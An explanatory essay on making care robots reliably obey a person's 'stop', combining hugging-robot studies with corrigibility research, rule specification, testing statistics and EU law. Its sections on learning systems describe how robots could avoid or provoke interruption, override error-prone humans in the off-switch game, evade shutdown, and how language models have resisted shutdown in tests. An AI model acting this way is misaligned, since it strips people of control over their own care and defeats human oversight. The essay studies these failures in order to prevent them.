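Hugging robots are an unusually direct test of release, because the machine holds a person who will soon want to leave. In the first experiment by Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker, 30 people each hugged a padded robot 12 times. A touch sensor on the robot's upper back detected when they let go or pressed to ask for release. In some hugs the robot let go at that signal, in others it let go after one second whether they were ready or not, and in others it held on for five seconds after the signal.

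Ackerman, in *The Importance of Teaching Robots to Hug*, reports that the robot's five-second delay in letting go sometimes caused "low-key panic". During at least one late release, 26 of the 30 people said something like "is it working?" or "it's not letting go". Yet afterwards they did not rate late release significantly worse than prompt release on comfort, happiness or safety. The hug that ended too soon got the lowest ratings.

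The gap between the comments and the ratings is the most useful result for anyone testing a care robot. A person can be alarmed while a machine holds on to her and still rate it well a minute later, perhaps because it eventually let go. A questionnaire given after a wash could miss a failure that a recording would show.

The dislike of short hugs does not mean that care robots should err towards holding on. These people had volunteered to hug a robot, and a hug that ends early can feel like rejection. Few people would feel rejected by a washing robot that let go of their arm too soon. Some self-described introverts told Block that they preferred hugging the robot to hugging friends and relatives, because it let them go when they were done.

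The first robot required people to put a hand on a particular spot on its back, which did not come naturally to everyone. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) describes the next version, which was meant to detect a wish for release whatever the person's arms were doing. Its inflated chest had a pressure sensor in the back chamber. When the person's hands left the robot's back, the pressure dropped and the robot's arms opened. The arms also opened if the person pushed against them hard enough to produce more than 20 newton-metres of torque at a shoulder or elbow joint.

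Having two signals matters for people who can give only one. Someone with a weak grip might never press hard enough on the robot's back for the first signal to work, but could give the second by leaning away. Leaning away also takes some strength. A person pushing 40 centimetres from the joint would need about 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up five kilograms. That is easy for most of the 32 people in the study, who were 21 to 60 years old, but might be too much for a frail 90-year-old woman.

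Those 32 people compared hugs that ended on their signal with hugs that ended at a fixed time, and 17 said they preferred to give the signal. The difference in ratings was small and not statistically significant. The fixed-time hugs ended one second after the arms had closed, so people complained that they were "too short", and the comparison did not test late release.

A later dissertation, Block's *HuggieBot*, concludes from six user studies that people dislike being held too long as much as being released too soon. The *HuggieBot* project also built software that recognises, with 88% accuracy, what a person is doing during a hug. That is accurate enough to choose a friendly response, but an error rate of about one in eight would be far too high for deciding whether to let someone go.

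Hugging also shows why freezing can be the worst choice. The second robot's joints are hard to push back while powered, so if it stopped by holding its position with its arms closed, it would trap the person inside them.

### After the stop

Once the person is safe, the robot should briefly say what has happened, for example "I've stopped. Your arm is on the towel." She may have her eyes shut or a cloth over her face, so a light alone may not be enough. If a fault caused the stop, the robot should say so, or she may think she did something wrong.

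The robot should then let go of the person, if that is safe, and ask what she wants, for example "Shall I carry on, change something, or leave it there?" If it stopped because someone on television shouted, a nod from her is enough to restart it.

The robot should not press her to continue, but it may have to tell her something unwelcome. "There is still soap on your arm" is useful information, particularly if the robot also offers her a wet cloth so she can wipe it off herself. The robot should not add "Your daughter will be upset if you don't finish," because that is pressure even if it is true.

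The robot also needs the woman's consent again before it resumes. A restart interlock helps by keeping the robot still when the power comes back or someone releases the emergency button. But an aide can clear the interlock with one press, which establishes only that the machine is ready, so the robot should then ask her whether to continue.

The robot should call a human if it has a fault, or if the person it is caring for seems hurt, does not answer, or cannot stay as she is, for instance because she is wet and the room is cold. It should report her current condition so that whoever comes can bring a dry towel or a second helper. If nobody replies within a few minutes, it should try someone else.

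A woman who stops a wash out of embarrassment probably won't want the robot to call her son. Before the first wash, she should choose whom the robot may call, and it should still ask her before calling them unless she is in danger or cannot answer.

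## Whether a learning system has reason to heed a stop

A robot can have a safe way to stop and still learn to keep people from using it. Suppose engineers train a bathing robot by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. They give it 10 points for every finished bath and nothing for a bath that somebody ends early. The robot misses out on 10 points whenever someone ends a bath early, so anything that makes stops rarer raises its score.

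Some of what the robot learned this way would be welcome, such as using warm water and a light touch, which lead to fewer stops. But it might also learn to finish the bath before the woman has decided to object, or to start when her evening tablets have made her drowsy. These examples are hypothetical but plausible, because the robot earns the same 10 points if she has no chance to object as it does if she has no complaint.

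A robot could learn to keep people from stopping it without any notion of a stop button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes how a learning program could lock a door or disable its human operator by chance, collect more reward because the trial lasted longer, and so learn to do it again.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds for learning agents, points out that an agent may also gain by getting itself switched off. A robot that lost points for every minute of a difficult bath might learn to scrub hard so that the woman being bathed would end the bath. Interruptibility therefore means that people can stop the system and that it has learned neither to avoid stops nor to provoke them.

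*Parenting* (2019) tested one remedy in a toy world where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. One cell on the way freezes the agent half the time, but pressing a button removes that risk. An agent rewarded only for speed learns to press the button. In 100 trials, agents trained instead on 50 judgements of short clips of their behaviour never learned to press it, because the judge never favours a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. A judge can easily see an agent press a button, but someone watching a clip of an evening bath might not realise that the robot had picked that hour because the woman was sleepy and less likely to stop it.

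### Learning as if nobody will stop it again

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules under which stopping a system does not distort what it learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These shutdowns make the reward for going outside much lower than the designers intended, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors.

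Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When the signal comes, a stopping policy, such as standing still, replaces the robot's learned policy. A learning rule is safely interruptible if, despite repeated stops, the policy it learns eventually does as well as the best policy for a world in which nobody will stop the robot again.

One term can decide whether a rule has this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard rules, both keep a running estimate of the reward that each action leads to. Leaving out the discount they apply to later rewards, they move the estimate for an action towards:

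Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action the robot actually takes

Suppose a gentle wash earns a robot 10 points if it finishes, but people stop half of these washes, which then earn 0. A hurried wash earns 8, and nobody has time to stop it. Sarsa includes the forced halts in its estimate of the value of starting a gentle wash, which settles around 5, so the robot learns to hurry. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best next action, which is still to carry on, so the estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps washing gently.

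Orseau and Armstrong fix the learning algorithm Sarsa by updating its estimates with an action its own policy would have chosen, rather than the one the stop imposed. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

The proofs depend on conditions that are poorly suited to a care robot. While it is learning, the robot must sometimes ignore the stop signal, because a robot that always halts at a certain point may never learn what happens after it. The proof for Q-learning allows, for example, a c/√n chance of ignoring a stop, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, the robot would ignore one stop in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. Engineers can accept that in a simulation, but a robot bathing a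 person should obey every stop, even if it learns less.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run, after the robot has tried every action in every situation again and again, which nobody should allow on a human body. It does not cover every training method either. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can have the property. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the policy-gradient methods in this family lack it as they stand, though a simple change sometimes fixes that.

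Rain has no bearing on how a robot should carry boxes, but a woman who stops a wash often does so because something is wrong with it. If the robot learned nothing from her stops, it would give her the same painful wash the next day. Designers should therefore ensure that a stop does not reduce the robot's reward, while letting her explanation change how it washes her, as a correction does.

### The off-switch game

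In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried instead to give the robot a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, the robot aims to do what is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

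Suppose a robot is about to wash a woman who may have a sore it cannot see. The wash would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows the good washes and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

Now suppose she misjudges a fraction e of the time, whichever kind of wash it is. She allows only 1 − e of the good washes and lets through e of the bad ones, so:

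value of waiting = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

| How often she misjudges | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Wait |
| One third | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4 | Act without asking |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result behind the top row. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the act could be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, they assumed that errors become rarer as more is at stake, which is more forgiving than assuming a fixed error rate. Even then, the robot does better by acting alone if it is confident enough and the person errs often enough.

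The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's error rate, e. If the robot put the chance of a good wash at 99%, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting would be worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it would do better not to wait if she erred more than about 2% of the time. A robot could become that confident after a year of washes without problems. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. A robot with no idea what someone likes is little use to her, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible.

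### Whose "stop" the robot would ignore

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this reasoning clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

In practice, the calculation could easily treat a person who is misheard like one who is confused. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a signal can mislead because the person is lying, because she is deceiving herself, or because the machine misheard. If a speech recogniser swaps a man's slurred "yes" and "no" 40% of the time, waiting for his answer is worth 3.2, the same as if he were confused. Even if his judgement is perfect, the robot would calculate that it does better by ignoring him.

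This problem is more direct for people with dementia. A designer who assumes that they misjudge their own care 40% of the time builds a robot that overrides them, even if it has no setting for legal capacity. An error in that assumption would be hard to discover, because a robot that never waits for their answer collects no evidence of what they would have said.

The robot might also ask and then disregard the answer. At a 40% error rate, hearing "stop" raises the chance that the wash is bad only from 20% to 27%, so carrying on is still worth about 1.8 points, compared with 0 for stopping. Neth uses this possibility to separate learning from deferring. A robot that values information has a reason to listen to the woman, but it isn't committed to doing what she says.

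In Neth's example, an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like a certain hotel. If her answers mislead it more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which a sufficiently confident robot should not defer. Such a robot may be right to carry on if its confidence is well founded. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. If the robot defers only when its starting beliefs are sensible, designers have to get those beliefs right instead.

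The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a separate condition for deference. A pain detector gives a care robot another source. The robot might take a relaxed face as proof that "stop" was a slip of the tongue, though today's detectors are far too weak to support that inference.

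### The case for obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on the estimate. If the person sometimes gives orders that do not serve her preferences, the estimating robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

This result assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

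They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first several orders (ten in the simulation) while checking whether its model would have led it to the same actions. If the model's actions often differ from the person's orders, the robot keeps obeying.

A bathing robot's model of what a person wants is bound to leave out things that matter to her, such as how cold the cloth feels or how embarrassing it is to have a stranger in the room. This makes the case for obedience unusually strong in personal care. The case is stronger for "stop" than for "scrub harder", because stopping usually leaves her less clean, while scrubbing harder could break her skin. A robot can therefore follow every order to do less and still refuse some orders to do more.

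### When each knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can be worthwhile for a robot to act without asking even a person who never makes a mistake, because she may lack information that the robot has.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code works on only one version of the user's operating system, either the old one or the new one. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on.

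| Benefit from running the code | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has new version | −1 | +5 |

Each combination is equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is then to say yes only if she has the new version, which gives an average value of 1. If the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, because the worst outcome there is mild, the average rises to 1.75. Both of them therefore do better when the assistant doesn't ask about old code, even though the user is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

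Giving the human more information, or the robot less, can backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases in which either change means the robot defers less under the best policy. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect. But if the robot can tell the human everything it observes, she can safely make the final decision.

The parallel with washing is close. A robot may see broken skin on a woman's back that she cannot see, while she feels a pain that its sensors cannot measure. The robot should tell her about the skin before she decides. It can never know everything she knows, because part of what matters is how the wash feels to her. In the game, always asking counts as a loss, and sometimes it will be one. That loss is easier to accept for a wash than for deleting files, because a wash that wrongly goes ahead is done to her body.

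### Stops that the robot does not get to judge

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though its goals might give it reasons to resist. The paper sets five requirements for a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. Any new systems it builds should also obey the button. When nobody presses the button, the system should do its job.

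One obvious way to meet these requirements is to reward the system for stopping, but the amount is hard to set. If a finished bath earns 10 points and a stop earns 2, the robot still gains by preventing stops. If a stop earns 15, the robot gains by provoking them. Making the two rewards equal removes both incentives in the simplest case. Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for manipulation and for blocking the button, but were sceptical because a capable system would then have a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalty did not cover.

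They worried about future systems that could deliberately disable a button, and noted that simple programs are easy to shut down. A bathing robot could learn to hurry long before it could plan to disable a button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad reports that some leading language models have resisted shutdown in tests, and that clearer instructions reduced or ended the resistance.

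*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests whether uncertainty about human values is enough to make a robot corrigible when its software contains a mistake. It uses a mathematical game in which the robot has a one-in-ten chance of a sign error that makes it count a certain harm as a benefit. In half of those cases, the error costs the human 50 points. The faulty robot ignores an instruction to shut down because it calculates that carrying on is best whatever the human prefers. No strategy gives the human a positive result on average.

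If the robot has a hard-coded rule to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can gain 0.9 points on average. But the advantage disappears if the robot can avoid situations in which people can shut it down. A bathing robot with a perfectly reliable voice override might learn to spend longer on a woman's hair because the running water drowns out her voice. Rewarding the robot equally for stopping and carrying on does not reliably help, because in Carey's game even a trivial gain from avoiding situations where it can be shut down is enough to make the robot avoid them.

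A care robot therefore needs an override that its learned policy cannot influence, and its designers have to prevent the robot from working where the override cannot detect a stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to put shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning, and recommends graded interventions, from slowing and pausing to full termination.

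Most of this work gives the power to stop a system to its creators, programmers or "human operators". The woman in the bath may be none of these, so a robot could be perfectly corrigible by its manufacturer and still not stop when she tells it to. Van Maris, Sumpter and colleagues (2021), in *The case for an intervention scale to design the balance of authority*, bring the question closer to care by asking whether the robot or the person using it has overall control while they work together. Relatives and care companies also have a claim to some control, but none of them should be able to take away her ability to stop the wash.

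### A stop as information and a stop as a right

In the off-switch game, the robot heeds a stop because it learns something from it about what is good for the woman. The argument assumes that the robot should do what is good for her, that it is unsure what that is, and that her decision is good evidence about it. Where all three premises hold, obeying her is the best way for the robot to achieve its own goal, so it has no motive to work around her.

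A stop can be better or worse evidence of what the person receiving care wants, and the robot itself assesses how good that evidence is. If it rates her judgement poorly, it has a reason to carry on, and this is most likely to happen with people who are confused, hard to understand or unusual. Designers could require the robot to assume that everyone judges well, but if they impose that rule whatever the evidence, they are no longer relying on what the stop reveals.

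Alternatively, a stop may be the exercise of a right. On this view, the woman has authority over what happens to her body, even when she decides badly, and the robot has no authority to override her. English law treats adults with mental capacity in much the same way. The robot then doesn't need to estimate whether she would be better off clean.

A right to stop the robot does not remove all uncertainty, because the robot still has to work out whether "stop" came from the person receiving care or from the television. But it now estimates only whether she gave the signal, not whether it was wise to do so. A man with slurred speech is better off under this rule, because a doubtful "stop" becomes a reason to pause and ask him, whereas in the off-switch game it could be a reason to proceed.

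The best objection to treating a stop as a right is that some people refuse care because of a mistake they would never endorse, like someone who refuses every change of a soiled dressing without knowing what an infection is. Requiring the robot to obey the stop while people decide whether the care has to go ahead answers most of this objection. The delay may still do harm if no nurse is near, and someone who thinks that only welfare matters could reasonably judge that harm too great.

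Thorstad suggests how an agent could honour a request without treating it as evidence. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. An artificial agent could likewise value finishing a person's bath but, once asked to stop, value stopping more. The example describes possible preferences but does not show that engineers can reliably train a robot to have them, which is one more reason for a separate override.

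Concern for a person's welfare is a reason to make a robot obey "stop" every time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies a robot whose goal is to preserve people's ability to achieve their own ends. Such a robot would, if it could, commit to responding to commands in a fixed way, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. A woman who knows that "stop" always works can risk letting the robot wash her sore shoulder. If the robot weighed each "stop" and only usually obeyed, she might reasonably refuse to let it start.

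## How to specify and test responsiveness

"Respect the person's wishes" is too vague for an engineer to test. A testable requirement specifies a signal, a response and a limit, for example that the robot must lift the cloth off the skin within one second of the person saying "stop". Writing it also makes a team settle awkward questions early, such as what the robot should do when someone says only "ow".

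### A specification for washing an arm

The table gives a small specification for a robot that washes a woman's forearm. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any standard. The woman should be able to make any of them stricter.

| Signal | Response | Time limit | Wiping force afterwards | Before washing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop", "no more", or a signal she chose, such as a switch or an upward look | Lift the cloth, lower her arm onto the towel, ask what she wants | 1 second to lift the cloth | None | A new yes |
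| A pull, push, gasp or grimace with no clear meaning | Lift the cloth, keep supporting her arm, ask once | 1 second | None | A yes; a second pull ends the wash |
| "Ow" or a cry | Lift the cloth, check how her arm is lying, ask what hurts | 1 second | None | A yes, then a lighter touch |
| "Gentler" or "not so hard" | Keep washing with less force | 1 second | At most half the earlier force, for the rest of the wash | Nothing, as she has not withdrawn consent |
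| "Not my elbow" | Move off the elbow and wash elsewhere | 1 second | None on the elbow | A yes before going back to the elbow |
| The robot can no longer detect the signal she uses | Lift the cloth and tell her why | 2 seconds | None | A working signal and a yes |

If the robot cannot interpret a signal, it pauses and asks. Neither silence nor a carer pressing "resume" counts as a yes.

The one-second limit would rule out a robot that takes 1.2 seconds to act on a spoken "stop", but a robot could meet the limit by pressing harder for most of a second and then lifting the cloth. The specification should therefore also forbid any rise in wiping force between the signal and the end of contact. The robot hand that supports the person's arm needs a separate limit. It may carry the weight of the forearm and hand, about 15 newtons for an average adult, but it must not tighten its grip or resist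 when the person pulls the arm away.

A robot that never washed anyone would meet all these requirements, so the specification also needs a measure of usefulness, such as finishing at least 95% of the washes that nobody objects to, with no more than one needless pause per wash on average.

### Rules with "unless"

Nurses, lawyers, ethicists and care recipients may all help to write such requirements, though few of them write software. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, give them a shared format. People write the rules in a formal language that resembles ordinary English, and software can then check them (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, *LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025). Published examples include rules for assistive robots and for a robot that helps people dress.

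*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a rule for a healthcare robot whose user tells it to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case it should refuse and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them anyway.

| | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains | Opens the curtains |
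| Undressed | Refuses and explains | Opens the curtains |

The general form is "when c0 then a0, unless c1 in which case a1, unless c2 in which case a2", where each c is a condition and each a is an action. A later exception overrides an earlier one.

The people writing a rule have to agree on exactly what each "unless" covers. For example, a rule might say "wash her arm, unless she asks for a gentler touch, in which case use less force, unless she says 'stop', in which case lift the cloth". If the second exception applied only within the first, "stop" would work only if she had already asked for a gentler touch.

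Some earlier work treated "unless" as an inclusive "or". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* rejects this reading because it leads to logical inconsistencies. The reading would also give the woman no protection, because "the robot washes her or she objects" is still true if the robot washes her while she objects.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), which uses an assistive robot called ALMI as its example, has developers work out a robot's rules and capabilities together. If they cannot find a stable combination, they should conclude that a robot that follows the rules is not feasible. This test is useful for personal care because a rule about refusal does not protect a woman whose refusals the robot cannot detect. Nobody should use that robot to wash her.

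*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The robot's default program handles severe physical problems separately from these rules. A clear "stop" should also work without the rules, so that the robot still stops if the software that applies them crashes.

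### Keeping someone warm or stopping

Suppose a team writes two rules for a dressing robot:

- When dressing starts in a cold room, finish within three minutes.
- When the person is distressed, stop dressing within one second and do not resume until she agrees.

The robot cannot always follow both rules, though each seems sensible. Suppose a woman becomes distressed after one minute, with one arm in a sleeve, and does not agree to continue. If the robot waits for her, it misses the three-minute deadline, and if it carries on, it breaks the rule about distress.

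Software can find such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), by Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, translates SLEEC rules into logical formulas for a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together. If it finds none for a given situation, the rules conflict there.

People then have to decide how to resolve the conflict. Here they could add an exception: "unless the person is distressed, in which case stop and offer her a blanket within 30 seconds". The deadline was meant to keep her warm, and a blanket, which she can also refuse, does that without forcing her arm into a sleeve.

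Some conflicts appear only when three rules apply together. Suppose the robot must back away from anyone its touch distresses, must call an aide whenever it backs away from someone half dressed, and must never call anyone without the person's permission. If a distressed, half-dressed woman refuses permission to call, the robot can follow any two of these rules but not all three. Without the first rule, for example, it could stay with her and would not need to call.

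The work on ALMI therefore both checks pairs of rules for problems as events unfold over time and uses LEGOS-SLEEC to check the whole set.

Rules can be bad even if they never conflict, as with "finish within three minutes" and "ignore distress." Troquard and colleagues say the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

### The stop rule in timed logic

Timed logic adds deadlines to ordinary logic, so that software can check a recording of a wash against a rule. The rule for "stop" could be:

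G (stop → F≤1 (¬wash W yes))

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", F≤1 means "at some point within one second", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if ever". The formula means that whenever she says "stop", the robot must stop washing within one second and not resume until she says yes, if she ever does.

Suppose she says "stop" 12 seconds into the wash. If the robot lifts the cloth at 12.6 seconds, hears her say yes at 38 and resumes at 40, it passes. If it lifts the cloth at 13.4 seconds, it fails for being too slow. If it lifts the cloth at 12.6 seconds but resumes at 20 without a yes, it fails because she had not consented.

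The rule uses W because the more common operator U, a strict "until", would require her to say yes eventually. The robot would then have a reason to keep asking her until she agreed, since it couldn't satisfy the rule otherwise.

The specification should also define "wash" to include any contact between the cloth and her skin. Otherwise, a robot that froze with the cloth pressed against a sore would pass.

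### From simulation to care recipients

Testing can start in simulation, where engineers can insert a "stop" at random moments in thousands of washes without risk to anyone. They can also vary how easily the simulated person can object, and check whether the robot has learned to hurry when the person can't object easily. Simulation is limited, though, because the simulated person moves only in the ways someone has programmed.

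Tests on a mannequin involve real motors, delays and friction. Engineers can play recorded voices over the sound of running water, and fit the mannequin with a motorised arm that pulls away while sensors inside it measure the force. They should also cover the robot's camera and cut its power to see what it does.

Actors can then provide a record of what each movement meant, which is hard to get from ordinary users. Before each trial, an actor reads a hidden instruction, such as "pull away because you want it to end" or "turn your arm to help". Researchers can compare the robot's response with the instruction and count the missed and false stops. Each actor also needs a separate word that ends the trial for real. This stage's weakness is that an acted spasm or slurred word may be quite unlike a real one.

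Care recipients should be the last group to try the system, starting with short, gentle washes while a carer stands by with a separate stop control. This group should include people with aphasia, slurred speech, weakness, tremor and spasms, each using their own signals. Researchers should test the system with the same people when they are rested and when they are tired, and afterwards ask each person whether they ever wanted to stop but gave no sign.

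After a missed stop, the team should return to an earlier stage, find the cause and repeat the tests. It should do the same after any change to the robot's software, because a retrained model can lose an ability that the old one had.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed-stop rate | Occasions when the robot went on or stopped too late, divided by all occasions when the person wanted it to stop or pause |
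| False-stop rate | Stops and pauses that the person did not want, divided by the number of washes |
| Stop latency | Time from the start of the signal to the end of the unwanted motion or contact |
| Force after signal | Highest force on the body between the signal and the end of contact, recorded separately for each robot hand |

The missed-stop rate depends on how researchers count the occasions when someone wanted to stop. If they count only the signals an observer noticed, refusals that nobody recognises will not affect the rate. In tests with actors, researchers can avoid this problem by giving the actors hidden instructions about when to want to stop. Interviewing care recipients about when they wanted to stop reduces the problem.

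Average latency can hide serious failures. If a robot stops in 0.5 seconds 99 times and takes 10 seconds once, its average is about 0.6 seconds, well within the limit, even though it kept washing one person for 10 seconds after she told it to stop. Researchers should therefore report the slowest stop and the share of stops that were late.

### What 300 successes can show

Suppose a robot obeys "stop" in 300 trials out of 300. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is:

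(1 − p)^n

A robot that misses 1% of stops would still have a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of a perfect score over 300 trials. A perfect score therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

| Trials with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If there are no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 1% after 300 trials. One miss in those 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 170 more trials without a miss to bring it back to 1%.

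Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how often people say "stop". In a care home where residents say it to robots 50 times a day, the robots would miss one every other day on average.

Trials are rarely independent, because the same person's voice and movements recur. Suppose ten people each say "stop" 30 times, and the robot either always understands a person or never does. The 300 trials then amount to a sample of ten people. Even if the robot misses none of them, it might fail completely for as many as 26% of people.

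An overall miss rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. If a robot obeys all 270 stop requests from people with clear speech but misses 3 of 30 from people with slurred speech, its miss rate is 1% overall but 10% for the second group. Researchers should report each group separately and recruit enough people in each to estimate its miss rate reliably.

### Testing refusal without causing harm

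Fully testing a pain detector requires someone to be in pain. Stopyn and colleagues used safe levels of heat and cold on older volunteers, which is defensible if people understand the purpose and can leave. Frightening a man with dementia is much harder to defend, because he may not know that the test will end.

Researchers have good reason to test thoroughly how a care system responds to refusal. Someone will eventually refuse a wash, and if researchers have never tested this, the first real refusal may happen in a bedroom with nobody else there. But there are less harmful ways to test it than provoking discomfort.

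Researchers can run the detector silently while human carers give ordinary care and the robot stays still, then compare the detector's output with what the person and the carer did. This adds no discomfort, but it involves recording intimate care, and people may react differently to a robot's touch. Researchers can also ask people with capacity to stop the robot at a few moments they choose during a comfortable wash. This tests, without hurting anyone, whether the robot obeys.

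The robot should never ignore a care recipient's "stop" on purpose. Researchers learned a lot in the hugging experiments by having the robot release people late, but those people had volunteered to hug a robot and did not depend on it for care.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act forbids researchers to do anything to which a participant who lacks capacity appears to object, except to protect them from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. A researcher therefore cannot keep washing someone to see how strongly they protest.

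### The people missing from the trials

The main trials of WAFFLE and CRAFTT recruited people without motor impairments, as does much of this research. It is reasonable to be cautious at first about exposing disabled people to an untested robot. But if developers don't test it with disabled people before selling it, the first disabled customers become the test subjects, with less supervision than in a trial.

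The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, gives regulators some leverage over this. Where an independent body examines a design before sale, a manufacturer that makes the machine in series but adapts each one to its user must provide specimens that represent the range of users. An examiner could reasonably ask why a feeding robot's specimens were all set up for people who speak clearly.

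Some groups are too small for large trials. Very few people have locked-in syndrome, and each may use a different signal. Another provision of the Regulation suggests an answer by requiring that, where applicable, users be able to test a machine's safety functions and the manufacturer supply any test procedures they need.

A robot could ask the person it washes for a practice stop before every wash and refuse to begin if it missed the signal. After 300 daily washes without a miss, that person would have good evidence about how their own robot responds to their signal. The evidence would still be incomplete, because practice stops are calmer than real ones.

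### What EU law requires in December 2026

EU law contains many rules about stopping machines, but most concern the people who operate or supervise them.

| Rules | When they apply | Whose stop they concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | The person assigned to oversee the system |
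| Machinery Directive | Until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 | Mainly the operator |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Mainly the operator, with some control for a person being lifted |
| AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Depends on what the Commission adopts |
| Medical Devices Regulation | Since 26 May 2021, with extra time for some older devices | No specific stop for the patient |

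Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The organisation using the system chooses those people, who in a care home might be nurses or a remote operator, and Article 14 does not require that a resident being bathed by a robot can also stop it.

It does not yet apply, either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it covers quality management.

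The July regulation also took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, so a bathing robot that counts only as machinery will not have to meet Article 14 directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act.

A discomfort detector might come under Article 14 of the AI Act sooner than the robot that uses it. Annex III includes emotion recognition, which probably covers software that infers fear from a face. Software that detects only pain would probably not count, because the Act's recitals treat pain as a physical state, not an emotion.

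Whether a stop function counts as a safety component may depend largely on how the manufacturer describes it. Under the July regulation, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve only user assistance or convenience do not qualify. A manufacturer might describe the software that recognises "gentler" or "stop" as a convenience. The software would still count as a safety component if its failure endangered someone, but it might not if its failure led only to an unwanted but harmless wash.

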